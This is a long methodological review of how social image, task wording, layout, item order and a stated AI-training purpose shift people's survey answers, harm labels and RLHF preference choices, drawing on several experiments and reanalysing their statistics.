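If people misreport to protect their social image, they should do it more when they have to speak to somebody. Kleven and Bergseteren tested this after Norway's 2019 local election by randomly assigning people to a phone interview or a web questionnaire and checking their answers about voting against the register. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 4.2% of people interviewed by phone said they had voted when they hadn't, compared with 2.8% of those who answered on the web. Both figures are far below the 26% in the table because they seem to count all respondents, most of whom had voted and so could not overreport.

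In both groups, 0.3% of voters wrongly denied voting. If phone interviews simply made people more careless, this error should have been more common by phone too. So the extra 1.4 percentage points of overreporting by phone are good evidence that having a person listen adds pressure. But two-thirds of the overreporting remained on the web, where nobody was listening. Some web respondents may have doubted that their answers were anonymous, and others may have wanted to think of themselves as people who vote.

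Removing the interviewer may do little to reduce misreporting when people fear consequences worse than disapproval. In a Dutch-led study of people known to have committed social security fraud, 25% of the 99 interviewed face to face admitted it, compared with 19% of the 47 who answered on a computer. The groups are too small to show that using a computer reduced admissions, but there is no sign that it increased them.

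### Claims about what one would do

Some surveys ask people to predict their own behavior. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues include, 65% of 156 people said they would return money they received by mistake, but only 32% returned any when it happened.

In *Inference from Biased Polls*, Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) tested whether people exaggerate their willingness to take an action more when they consider it more virtuous. University of Arkansas students answered privately online. One group of 91 made choices about eight actions, each involving one dollar, and knew that one of the choices would take effect. Another group of 96 only said what they would do. Another 39 students rated how they, and most other people, would feel about each action, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

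| Action | Rated virtue | Really chose it | Said they would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to a children's hospital | 9.15 | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Donate to public radio | 6.14 | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Donate to the Republican Party committee | 4.72 | 7.7% | 20.8% |
| Donate to the Democratic Party committee | 4.53 | 12.1% | 25.0% |
| Take a dollar from a charity donation | 4.07 | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Donate to Donald Trump's campaign | 3.80 | 11.0% | 17.7% |
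| Donate to Joe Biden's campaign | 3.74 | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Steal a dollar from another participant | 2.18 | 25.3% | 19.8% |

Overstatement rose by 3.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived virtue. Suppose that a share θ of students claim the virtuous action whatever they would really do. If a share c really choose it, the share who claim it is c + θ(1 − c), so the overstatement is θ(1 − c). For the hospital, the overstatement was 0.135 and 1 − c was 0.385, so θ is about 0.35. Under this assumption, about a third of the students who would have kept their dollar would say they'd give it away, which is not far from the share of nonvoters who say they voted.

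The 3.1 figure is less certain than its tiny p-value makes it look. It is based on 312 ratings, but these come from 39 people rating the same eight actions. With one observation per action, the relationship is only borderline significant.

Money could also explain this pattern. Each donation costs a dollar, while stealing and taking from charity each earn one. People who forget about the dollar when nothing is at stake will overstate all six donations and understate both thefts, even if they have no wish to look good. Among the six donations, which all cost the same, overstatement rises by only about 0.9 points per point of rated virtue, compared with about 2.2 across all eight actions. The students probably did overstate their virtue, but the experiment can't cleanly separate this from carelessness about imaginary money.

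### Private and public opinions

Researchers can't check people's opinions against records, so they compare what people say when promised anonymity with what they say when they believe others will see their answers. Braghieri (2024) made this comparison in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, with 1,699 students at two University of California campuses. All the students read that about 200 fellow students would see results from the survey. The private group was told that the researchers would share only totals and that nobody could link their answers to them. The public group was told that the researchers would share individual answers and already had their names on file. In the last of three waves, the screen also displayed the student's name to those in the public group. The researchers did not actually pass on any names.

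Students then rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive topics such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and racial microaggressions. For comparison, they also rated statements on topics such as import tariffs and school uniforms. A separate survey had shown which answers students considered more acceptable on campus.

In Braghieri's online appendix, which pools the waves, public answers to the sensitive statements were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end (standard error 0.07). For individual statements, the shift was between 0.1 and 0.3 points on the 11-point scale. Answers to the comparison statements hardly moved, so the public condition didn't just make students answer differently in general. Both groups also saw the same wording, so they probably didn't understand the questions differently.

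The effect is small and only just distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft, Braghieri (2021), reported a shift of 0.24 based on the first wave of about 320 students, so the estimate almost halved as the sample grew. The later estimate may still understate the total bias, because students in the private group could shade their answers to protect their self-image even with no peers to impress, and comparing the groups would miss this.

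In the first wave, answers shifted more among moderates and conservatives, whose private views were further from the campus norm, than among liberals. The gap between the two camps was one and a half times as large in private as in public. The audience affected written answers too. About 30% of the private group said it was acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk, and the share was roughly ten percentage points higher in the public group.

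### Can a reader undo the distortion?

If everyone exaggerated by the same rule, a reader who knew the rule could reverse it. In the toy model from the first section, a labeler who gives a weight of 0.25 to a norm of 80 reports 0.8y* + 16, where y* is her private rating. Multiplying her report by 1.25 and subtracting 20 recovers y* exactly.

Braghieri's theoretical model explains why applying the same correction to everyone fails when people care about their image to different degrees. Suppose one labeler privately thinks 20 and gives the norm a weight of 1, so she reports 50. Another thinks 40, ignores the norm and reports 40. Their reports are in the wrong order, and applying the same correction to both gives 42.5 and 30, which doesn't fix the order. Braghieri calls this mixing of sincere and image-conscious answers "scrambling".

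Braghieri estimated how much information students' public answers lost by measuring how well answers predicted things like political affiliation and donations. Orlando's summary for Bocconi University, *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, reports a loss of 30 to 50 percent. An average shift of only 0.13 standard deviations can therefore accompany a large loss of information about what individuals think.

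People are also poor at correcting for this misreporting intuitively. Brownback and colleagues paid 271 students to guess how many people had really chosen each action, after showing them a sample of either real choices or hypothetical claims. The guessers sensibly gave less weight to the claims, but they didn't discount them more for actions that people overstated more. They also gave no extra weight to unexpectedly unflattering claims, which are more believable because people could have lied to look better. Students from the same university could identify the virtuous actions when asked directly, so the guessers probably had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

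### Moral judgments in front of an audience

Moral dilemmas resemble harm labels more closely than tax returns do, because people have to judge whether an act is acceptable. In one well-known dilemma, townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby who would give them all away. In *The strategic moral self*, Rom and Conway (2018) studied how people use such judgments to present themselves. Rom's (2017) dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, includes the same work and gives the designs and numbers.

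People knew how their answers would make them look. Participants rated a student called Brad 5.00 out of 7 for warmth if he refused to smother the baby and 4.03 if he was willing to. Other participants made the choice themselves and predicted how warm people would think they were. Those who refused expected a rating of 5.16, and those who were willing expected 3.36.

In the most informative experiment, 200 Mechanical Turk workers imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half read that the foundation was looking for someone skilled and ambitious, and half that it wanted someone good-natured and helpful. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to cause harm in order to prevent greater harm. Each person gave three answers:

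| Answer | Foundation values competence | Foundation values warmth |
|---|---|---|
| What the interviewers expect | 5.64 | 4.60 |
| What I think privately | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| What I would say to the interviewers | 5.40 | 4.37 |

People who wanted to seem warm and people who wanted to seem competent didn't differ significantly in their private answers, but their public answers differed by about a point, or 0.45 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from those who wanted to seem warm, whose public answers were 0.91 points lower than their private ones. Those who wanted to seem competent gave public answers only 0.24 points higher than their private ones.

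Two related experiments found similar shifts. German students accepted more harm when they thought a study measured logical reasoning (mean 4.74) than when they thought it measured emotional competence (4.06). The difference is about 0.46 standard deviations, although the dissertation reports 1.70, which doesn't fit the means. American participants who imagined applying for a job as a military physician accepted more harm when the advertisement stressed toughness than when it stressed care. In both experiments, the description may have changed people's actual views by bringing different considerations to mind, but the stable private answers in the scholarship experiment count against this explanation.

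The scholarship interviewers were imaginary. Participants also gave the expected, private and public answers one after another, so they could easily guess that the researchers were looking for a difference. Some of the 0.45 may be a demand effect. The experiment is good evidence that people know how to tailor a moral judgment to an audience, but weak on how much they do so in front of a real audience.

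Rom also reviews experiments with real social contact. In one, Kundu and Cummins had confederates answer dilemmas first, and participants tended to follow them. Bostyn and Roets found that participants conformed more when the others refused harm. But Lucas and Livingstone found that people who had first socialized with others were more willing to accept harm, perhaps because they had already shown that they were friendly. An audience can therefore shift the same judgment in either direction. Conformity also isn't always about image, since other people's answers can give someone a reason to reconsider.

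### From one's own conduct to other people's words

Labelers judge other people's messages or a model's answers, so they rarely have to confess to anything, and they don't risk a fine for their answers. Denial rates for tax evasion and fraud are therefore a poor guide to how far labelers misreport harm. Still, people draw conclusions about someone from the judgments they make, as they did with Brad, and a labeler may worry that excusing an ugly joke will make her look as if she enjoys such jokes.

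Braghieri's experiment is the closest match, because it concerns opinions on contested topics. If an audience moved harm ratings by the same 0.13 standard deviations, the share of flagged items would rise only modestly, as in the earlier example of a fixed cutoff. Labelers could feel less pressure than the students in the experiment, since they usually work alone and their friends never see the labels. They could also feel more, because a requester who sees each label can stop sending them work, while the students risked only their peers' disapproval.

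The students whose views were furthest from the campus norm shifted their answers the most. If labelers behave the same way, a project that recruits people with varied views to learn where they disagree will record less disagreement than there is.

A good overall score could also hide distortion, as it did in the Norwegian survey. Suppose 90% of items are uncontroversial and labelers report their views on them faithfully, but misreport their views on a quarter of the rest. Their labels would match their private views 97.5% of the time, but all the errors would be in the contested items, where the project usually most needs human judgment.

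## How does the wording of a labeling task change what people call harmful?

Requesters can change what labelers flag without hinting at the answer they want. In one experiment that kept the tweets and definitions the same, splitting two questions across screens or reordering them changed the share of tweets people flagged by up to seven percentage points. In another, people found up to 20 points fewer violations when asked whether an item breaks a rule than when asked whether it has the features the rule forbids.

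When the wording changes, labelers seem mostly to be answering a somewhat different question or saving effort. A desire to please the requester probably explains little of the change in their labels, though these experiments were not designed to measure each cause separately.

### The labeler's view or the requester's rules

Whether a shift in labels is an error depends on what the requester wants to measure. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which invite the labeler's own view, from prescriptive instructions, which impose the requester's rules. Disagreement between labelers is part of the answer if a researcher wants to know what different people find hateful, but if a company wants to enforce its content policy, disagreement means that someone misapplied the policy or that the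 policy is unclear.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 labelers to three groups of 20, who all judged the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

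Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement we'd expect by chance. If P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the chance agreement, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did nothing to bring labelers together. They seem to have fallen back on their own views until they had detailed guidelines to follow.

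The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often people chose the rarer label, presumably "hateful". For the own-view group, Pₑ is about 0.67, which is the chance agreement when one of two labels makes up about 20% of answers. The share is also about 20% with the short definition, and about 17% with the detailed guidelines. So the guidelines hardly changed how many posts people called hateful, but they made people agree more on which posts were hateful.

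When a labeling task gives annotators only a short definition, the labels are hard to use. The annotators don't all apply the same rules, and the requester hasn't clearly asked for their personal opinions either.

Explicit instructions don't stop people from applying their own standards. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people who checked AI-generated images for safety often flagged bias and sexual content that the instructions barely mentioned. Some projects now ask for more than one perspective. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters judged both how harmful an image seemed to them and how harmful others would find it.

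### Forbidden features and broken rules

A company could enforce a rule by asking labelers which forbidden features an item has and then applying the rule automatically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the item breaks the rule. They wrote four fictional rules and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. The last column shows how many more violations they got by asking about features than by asking directly.

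| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
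| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

In the feature condition, labelers said whether an item had each of the three features, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a labeler found at least one feature. In the rule condition, labelers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labeled each item in each condition, and 3,373 Mechanical Turk workers took part.

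The two methods should give the same answer, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. But people in the rule condition found fewer violations in all four settings. They also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals, and was 63% among meals whose features labelers disagreed about.

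The forum comments most closely match harm labeling, and they had one of the smaller gaps. A safety project therefore shouldn't expect a 20-point gap just because one appeared for meals and dogs.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that labelers give an item the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Let F be the cost of a wrong accusation and M the cost of missing a violation. A labeler who thinks that a feature is present with probability p should then say yes only if

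p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly applying a label is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold for applying it is 50% confidence. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 67%. A labeler who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then call it short but wouldn't say that it breaks the dress code.

Some of the gap may arise because labelers in the feature condition have three chances to flag an item. Suppose they wrongly say yes to each question 5% of the time. An item with none of the features would then count as a violation 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the time in the feature condition, compared with 5% for a single verdict. The extra chances can't explain why people reported fewer individual features in the rule condition, unless they adjusted those answers to fit the verdict they had just given. Such adjustment seems unlikely to be the main reason,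 since asking for the verdict after the features made no significant difference.

To check whether labelers in the feature condition lacked context, the researchers told another group what the labels were for, such as judging whether clothes were suitable for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those in the rule condition. For comments, mentioning that the text should be "respectful" raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether items complied with the rule, instead of whether they violated it, had no significant effect.

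The researchers released the tasks for each condition in successive batches instead of randomly assigning each worker, so different kinds of people may have picked up different batches. However, the gap remained after the researchers controlled for age and gender.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with rule labels. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to wrongly report a violation. Using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model to rule labels improved its performance by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved performance by 2.1%.

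These comparisons use the rule labels as the standard of correctness, which is right for a requester who wants to reproduce people's verdicts. But we can't tell from the experiment whether people were too lenient about the rules or too quick to report the features.

### Five layouts of one task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of a labeling task and kept the tweets, definitions and examples the same. They randomly assigned each of 917 Prolific members in the US to one of five versions. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and each of the 3,000 tweets got three labels per version.

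| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D. Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E. Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

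If people flag tweets above a fixed cutoff and perceived severity follows a bell curve, the layouts with the lowest and highest shares of flagged tweets differ by about 0.19 standard deviations for both labels. That is slightly more than the average difference of 0.13 standard deviations between opposite weak cues in the experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth. Comparing the most extreme of five layouts exaggerates the typical effect, but a layout that a requester chooses for convenience can evidently matter about as much as a weak cue.

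Kern and colleagues suspect that layout A, which shows the hate speech and offensive language boxes together, is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Labelers could tick both boxes, but some may have stopped after the first one that fitted. Seeing the options together may also have made them think harder about the difference. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations and wrote that they should have included a version with the boxes in reverse order.

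In layouts D and E, people went through all their tweets twice, once for hate speech and once for offensive language, and they used each label more often when it came first. They flagged 33.5% of tweets as hate speech in the first pass and 31.8% in the second. For offensive language, the figures were 59.0% and 54.4%. We would expect this pattern if labelers flag less as they tire.

Question order mattered much less when people answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels between layouts B and C, but a simple comparison of the two shares gives about 2, so this difference deserves less weight than the larger ones.

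It's hard to predict whether labelers will flag more tweets when questions share a screen or appear on separate ones. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, labelers found offensive language in 40% of tweets when the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, and in 34% to 35% when they were on separate screens. A year later, labelers flagged less offensive language with one screen than with two. In both experiments, people flagged more hate speech when they answered the hate speech question first, but the gap shrank from seven percentage points to between one and two.

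The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, separately on the labels from each layout. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged tweets, using test labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy was 0.772 with training labels from layout A and between 0.792 and 0.802 with the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. Models didn't do better on test labels from the layout they were trained on, so the differences weren't simply due to each model learning its own labelers' habits.

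A large change in labels doesn't always change a model's score by much. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers, and 27.5% of the prompts got a different yes-or-no label. Training on the new labels raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. The study didn't randomize the wording of the task, so we can't tell how many of the labels changed because of the wording.

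### What labelers saw before

A labeler's answer can also depend on how many items she has already seen and what they were like. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation, includes a 2024 study of order effects that built on the layout experiments. In that study, labelers became significantly less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on, though the effect was small.

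Beck also describes initial evidence of a contrast effect, in which people judge an item as more different from the previous one than they otherwise would. Labelers found a tweet less hateful if they had just seen a more hateful one. Similarly, one labeler for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. That is only one person's impression, but it suggests that contrast effects aren't limited to hate speech.

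If contrast effects hold more widely, a batch full of extreme material will make milder harms look acceptable. Putting the items in random order keeps the same ones from always being affected, but if people tire and flag less in the second half, the overall share of items flagged still falls.

### Changing only the preference question

A training algorithm that learns from people's choices between two options relies on an assumption about why they prefer one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether changing the question could make people's choices fit that assumption better. Participants learned a scoring system and then compared short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. A move on plain road subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50.

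The experiment involved two assumptions about how people choose:

- **Partial return.** People prefer the route that has earned more points so far.
- **Regret.** People prefer the route that gives up less of the best score they could have achieved.

Suppose the destination is four moves away on plain road. Route A makes three moves toward it and has −3 points, but one more move brings the total to 47. Route B makes three moves in the opposite direction over squares with coins and has 0 points. The coins stay in place, so the vehicle loses few points on the way back, and its best possible total is 46. Route B has the better partial return but a regret of 1, while route A has no regret.

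Both assumptions turn scores into probabilities with the same formula, where s is either the partial return or the regret with a minus sign:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

People should choose route A about 5% of the time if they go by partial return and 73% of the time if they go by regret. If they go by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it may infer from their choices that they dislike coins.

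The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This wording raised the share of choices that fitted partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" This wording didn't increase the share that fitted regret, which was 68.7%, compared with 69.9% in the control group. People may already have been judging the routes by regret.

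These results are fragile. Each group had only nine people after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants, mostly for failing comprehension and attention checks. The main statistical tests treat the roughly 435 choices in each group as independent, although each person made about 48 of them. If choices by the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would be about 1.8 times as large, and the ten-point increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

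Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained the vehicle on the choices. It learned near-optimal driving more often with either of the new questions than with the neutral one, as long as the algorithm made the matching assumption. This makes sense for partial return, because people's choices had fit the assumption better. The choices had hardly changed for regret, so that improvement may be due to chance.

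A follow-up added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. This separated regret from the change in expected score, because a good decision could now have a bad outcome. Neither new question significantly increased the fit with its intended assumption. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider expected scores, but significantly shifted their choices toward regret. Teaching people to calculate the relevant score worked better than rewording the question, raising the fit with partial return from 53.7% to 75.5% and with regret from 68.8% to 75.4%.

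Driving on a grid is very different from judging harm. People who compare chatbot answers usually judge single responses, where the distinction between partial return and regret mostly disappears. The distinction could matter more as people compare long sequences of actions by AI agents. A labeler asked which of two agents behaved better might choose the one that caused less damage or the one that took fewer risks, and they may not be the same agent.

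### Recalling experience before labeling

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, kept the harm question the same but changed what labelers had in mind when they answered it. Of 104 Prolific participants, 60 first read a short scene, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked about their connection to the topic, and a language model turned their answers into a short first-person story they could reread while labeling. The other 44 started labeling right away. Everyone rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

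People who had talked about their experience rated the posts 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 in the control group. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds would plausibly read differently.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a demand effect, since labelers may have guessed that the researchers wanted more sensitivity to harm. Their main argument against it is that the ratings also became more varied. Entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 bits if all five ratings are equally common, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. They argue that the ratings should have become more similar if the conversation had pushed people toward one expected answer.

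A demand effect can also make ratings more varied. Suppose every labeler privately rates a post 2, but half say 3 to please the researchers. The average rises to 2.5, and the entropy of the ratings rises from 0 to 1 bit. Demand only reliably makes ratings more similar if people respond to it in similar ways. When de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth asked people for a favor, they responded in different ways.

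The results for individual topics are more useful, although some are based on as few as six posts. For posts about religion, the average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same. That could be a demand effect, or labelers may have noticed the same hidden meaning. For posts about gender, the average rating barely moved, from 2.94 to 2.88, but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Labelers who simply wanted to seem sensitive to harm should have rated these posts higher too.

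Labelers also gave different reasons. In a subsample of 24 people, the share of written explanations that drew on personal experience, group membership or familiar patterns of hostile speech rose from 21% to 51%. This suggests people were weighing different considerations, as in a framing effect. But the researchers had told this group that lived experience mattered, so some people may have mentioned it because they thought they should.

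### Demand, a different question or less effort?

A demand effect probably doesn't explain the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found. People who are given a list of prohibitions and asked to check for violations would probably guess that the requester wants to find some, yet people in the rule condition found fewer. Social image doesn't explain the gap well either, because the gaps were largest for meals and dogs. Fatigue may have contributed a little, since the rule task took longer, but Beck found only a small effect of time on task. The most plausible explanation is that most people treat "Is this dog large?" and "Does this dog break the rule?" as different questions, even when the rule makes them logically equivalent.

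Saving effort probably explains more of the differences between Kern and colleagues' layouts. It fits the lower shares in the second pass and may also explain why people ticked fewer boxes on a single screen. The available answers can also change how people understand a question. A labeler who dislikes a tweet and can only say whether it is hate speech may say yes to show her disapproval, even if she would have chosen "offensive" on a screen with both options. This could explain why the hate speech label was most common in layout D. A demand effect is also possible, because fifty questions in a row about hate speech may lead labelers to think the requester expects to find a lot of it.

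Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately asked a different question. A participant who reads "immediate outcomes" and judges immediate outcomes is following instructions, not showing a demand effect. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, a demand effect and a real change of view are both plausible, and we can't determine from the data how large each one was.

### A design that would separate the causes

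A project could measure these causes by combining different wordings with demand treatments. Take the choice between asking about features and asking about a rule. The project would randomly assign each labeler to one of the questions, and also to a cue that the researchers expect more flags, a cue that they expect fewer, or no cue. The results might look like these invented figures for the share of items flagged:

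| | Expect fewer flags | No cue | Expect more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature question | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Rule question | 33% | 35% | 37% |

Without cues, the gap is 15 points. The bounds from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth put the gap without any demand effect between 48 − 37 = 11 and 52 − 33 = 19 points. At most four of the 15 points could come from labelers trying to please the requester, if the cues are stronger than any hints in the questions. The cues should mention only how researchers expect people to answer, not what counts as harmful.

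To measure fatigue, the project would put the items in a random order for each labeler and compare the gap on early items with the gap on late ones. To test whether labelers were saving effort, it could randomly vary whether a yes or a no requires an extra click. If the gap shrinks when flagging an item becomes easier, some labelers were avoiding work. A few items with obvious answers would show how often labelers make careless mistakes.

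Finally, labelers would answer both questions about a few items on the same screen. A labeler who then says that a comment is obscene but doesn't break the rule is probably drawing the distinction on purpose. If the gap between the two answers disappears, she may have overlooked the connection before, or she may now be trying to look consistent. Asking her to explain a few answers would help show which.

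This would take a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between opposite cues, each of the six groups needs about 2,450 independent labels. If each person labels 20 items and answers from the same person correlate at 0.05, each group needs about 4,780 labels, or 239 people. The total, about 1,430 people, is more than Kern and colleagues recruited but less than half the number in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues.

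## Do people answer differently when they know who is asking and what the labels are for?

People who knew that their choices would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers of money than people who didn't know, by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. This effect is larger than that of most hints about what a researcher expects. Other facts about the requester seem to matter less. Naming a university or a marketing firm as a survey's sponsor had no detectable effect on the quality of answers. Paid labelers who were told that they were helping cancer researchers did more work, but not significantly better work.

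None of these experiments varied a stated AI safety purpose while people labeled harmful content, so their bearing on safety labels is indirect.

### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

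In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people on Prolific responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from other participants. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people read that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 people in the control group saw no mention of training.

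The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers. They may have done this to earn more themselves later, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the follow-up session, where the bonus rate was three times as high. A second experiment with 335 people therefore added a group who read that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to meet it themselves.

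Treiman and colleagues show acceptance rates only in charts, but we can estimate the size of the shift from their t statistics. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the difference in standard deviation units is roughly

d ≈ t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In the first experiment, t was 2.62 for unfair offers, which gives a Cohen's d of 2.62 × √(1/110 + 1/103), or about 0.36. The table shows how much less often each training group accepted offers than the control group did.

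| Group | People | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, will meet the AI | 110 | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, will meet the AI | 127 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, only others will meet it | 107 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The effect on fair offers in the second experiment came mostly from offers of $4, which are barely fair. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference in either experiment.

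In de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's version of this game, the gap between responders given opposite cues was 0.28 standard deviations for weak cues and 0.75 for strong ones. Telling people about the AI training changed their choices by a similar amount, even though it didn't mention an expected answer. The comparison is loose because Treiman and colleagues averaged each person's choices over many offers, which reduces random variation and so makes the difference look larger when measured in standard deviations.

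The sacrifice was also small. Participants received 5% of their share from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might not give up larger sums.

### Shaping the system or looking good?

The researchers attribute this to people wanting to make the AI fair. On this account, a responder behaves much like a voter who takes the cheapest flight available but supports a tax on flying, because the vote concerns a rule for everybody. A responder might accept $2 if nothing else depended on it, but refuse if accepting would teach an AI that $2 is a decent offer. She might refuse even if she thought the requester wanted an AI that bargains hard, because she isn't trying to please the requester.

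But the 2023 experiments don't rule out the other motives. Only the training groups saw the webcam, which may have made them feel watched as well as reminding them about the AI. If so, some of them may have rejected stingy offers to avoid looking greedy or weak. The repeated mentions of AI training may also have led people to guess that the researchers hoped they would teach the AI something. Showing everyone the webcam would address the first problem, and demand treatments would help with the second.

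An observer can change people's choices even with no control over their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. When a recommendation differed from their first answer, the control group switched to it 79% of the time. The reviewed group switched 6.9 percentage points less often and gave fewer correct answers as a result, although everyone was paid only for performance. Presumably the reviewed participants didn't want to look dependent on the AI.

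One further result is hard to explain as voting. The team also told some people that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained, and the results were "remarkably similar", according to a feature by TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research. If the AI would never make anyone an offer, rejecting offers could hardly improve how it treated people, although participants may have imagined that somebody would use it later.

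Kool is unsure about participants' motives. In WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, he suggests that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". That would be closer to a framing effect, in which mentioning training makes fairness more prominent. The researchers did not ask participants why they acted as they did.

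### Habit, intuition and reading the notice

People can keep behaving differently after the reason for the change is gone. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to the university. After playing once, participants could return for another session, in which they learned that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had previously trained an AI still played differently from those who hadn't.

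The researchers conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent, and some may not have believed that the training had stopped. Whatever the cause, a requester can't assume that labelers return to their earlier standards when they move to a project with a different purpose. Anyone comparing labels with and without a stated purpose should use different people for each condition, or at least collect the labels without a stated purpose first.

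In most of these games, rejecting an unfair offer could benefit the responder in the long run. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) removed this incentive by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, the AI would learn to respond to proposals, and participants or others like them would later make proposals to it. Accepting unfair offers was now the way to earn the most, because it paid immediately and taught the AI to accept unfair offers later, but participants still rejected them.

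Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. This follows only if deliberation means working out how to earn the most. Someone could also think carefully and decide that an AI shouldn't reward greed, even their own. The result is good evidence that people weren't following a purely selfish plan, but it doesn't show whether they acted on a gut reaction or a considered principle.

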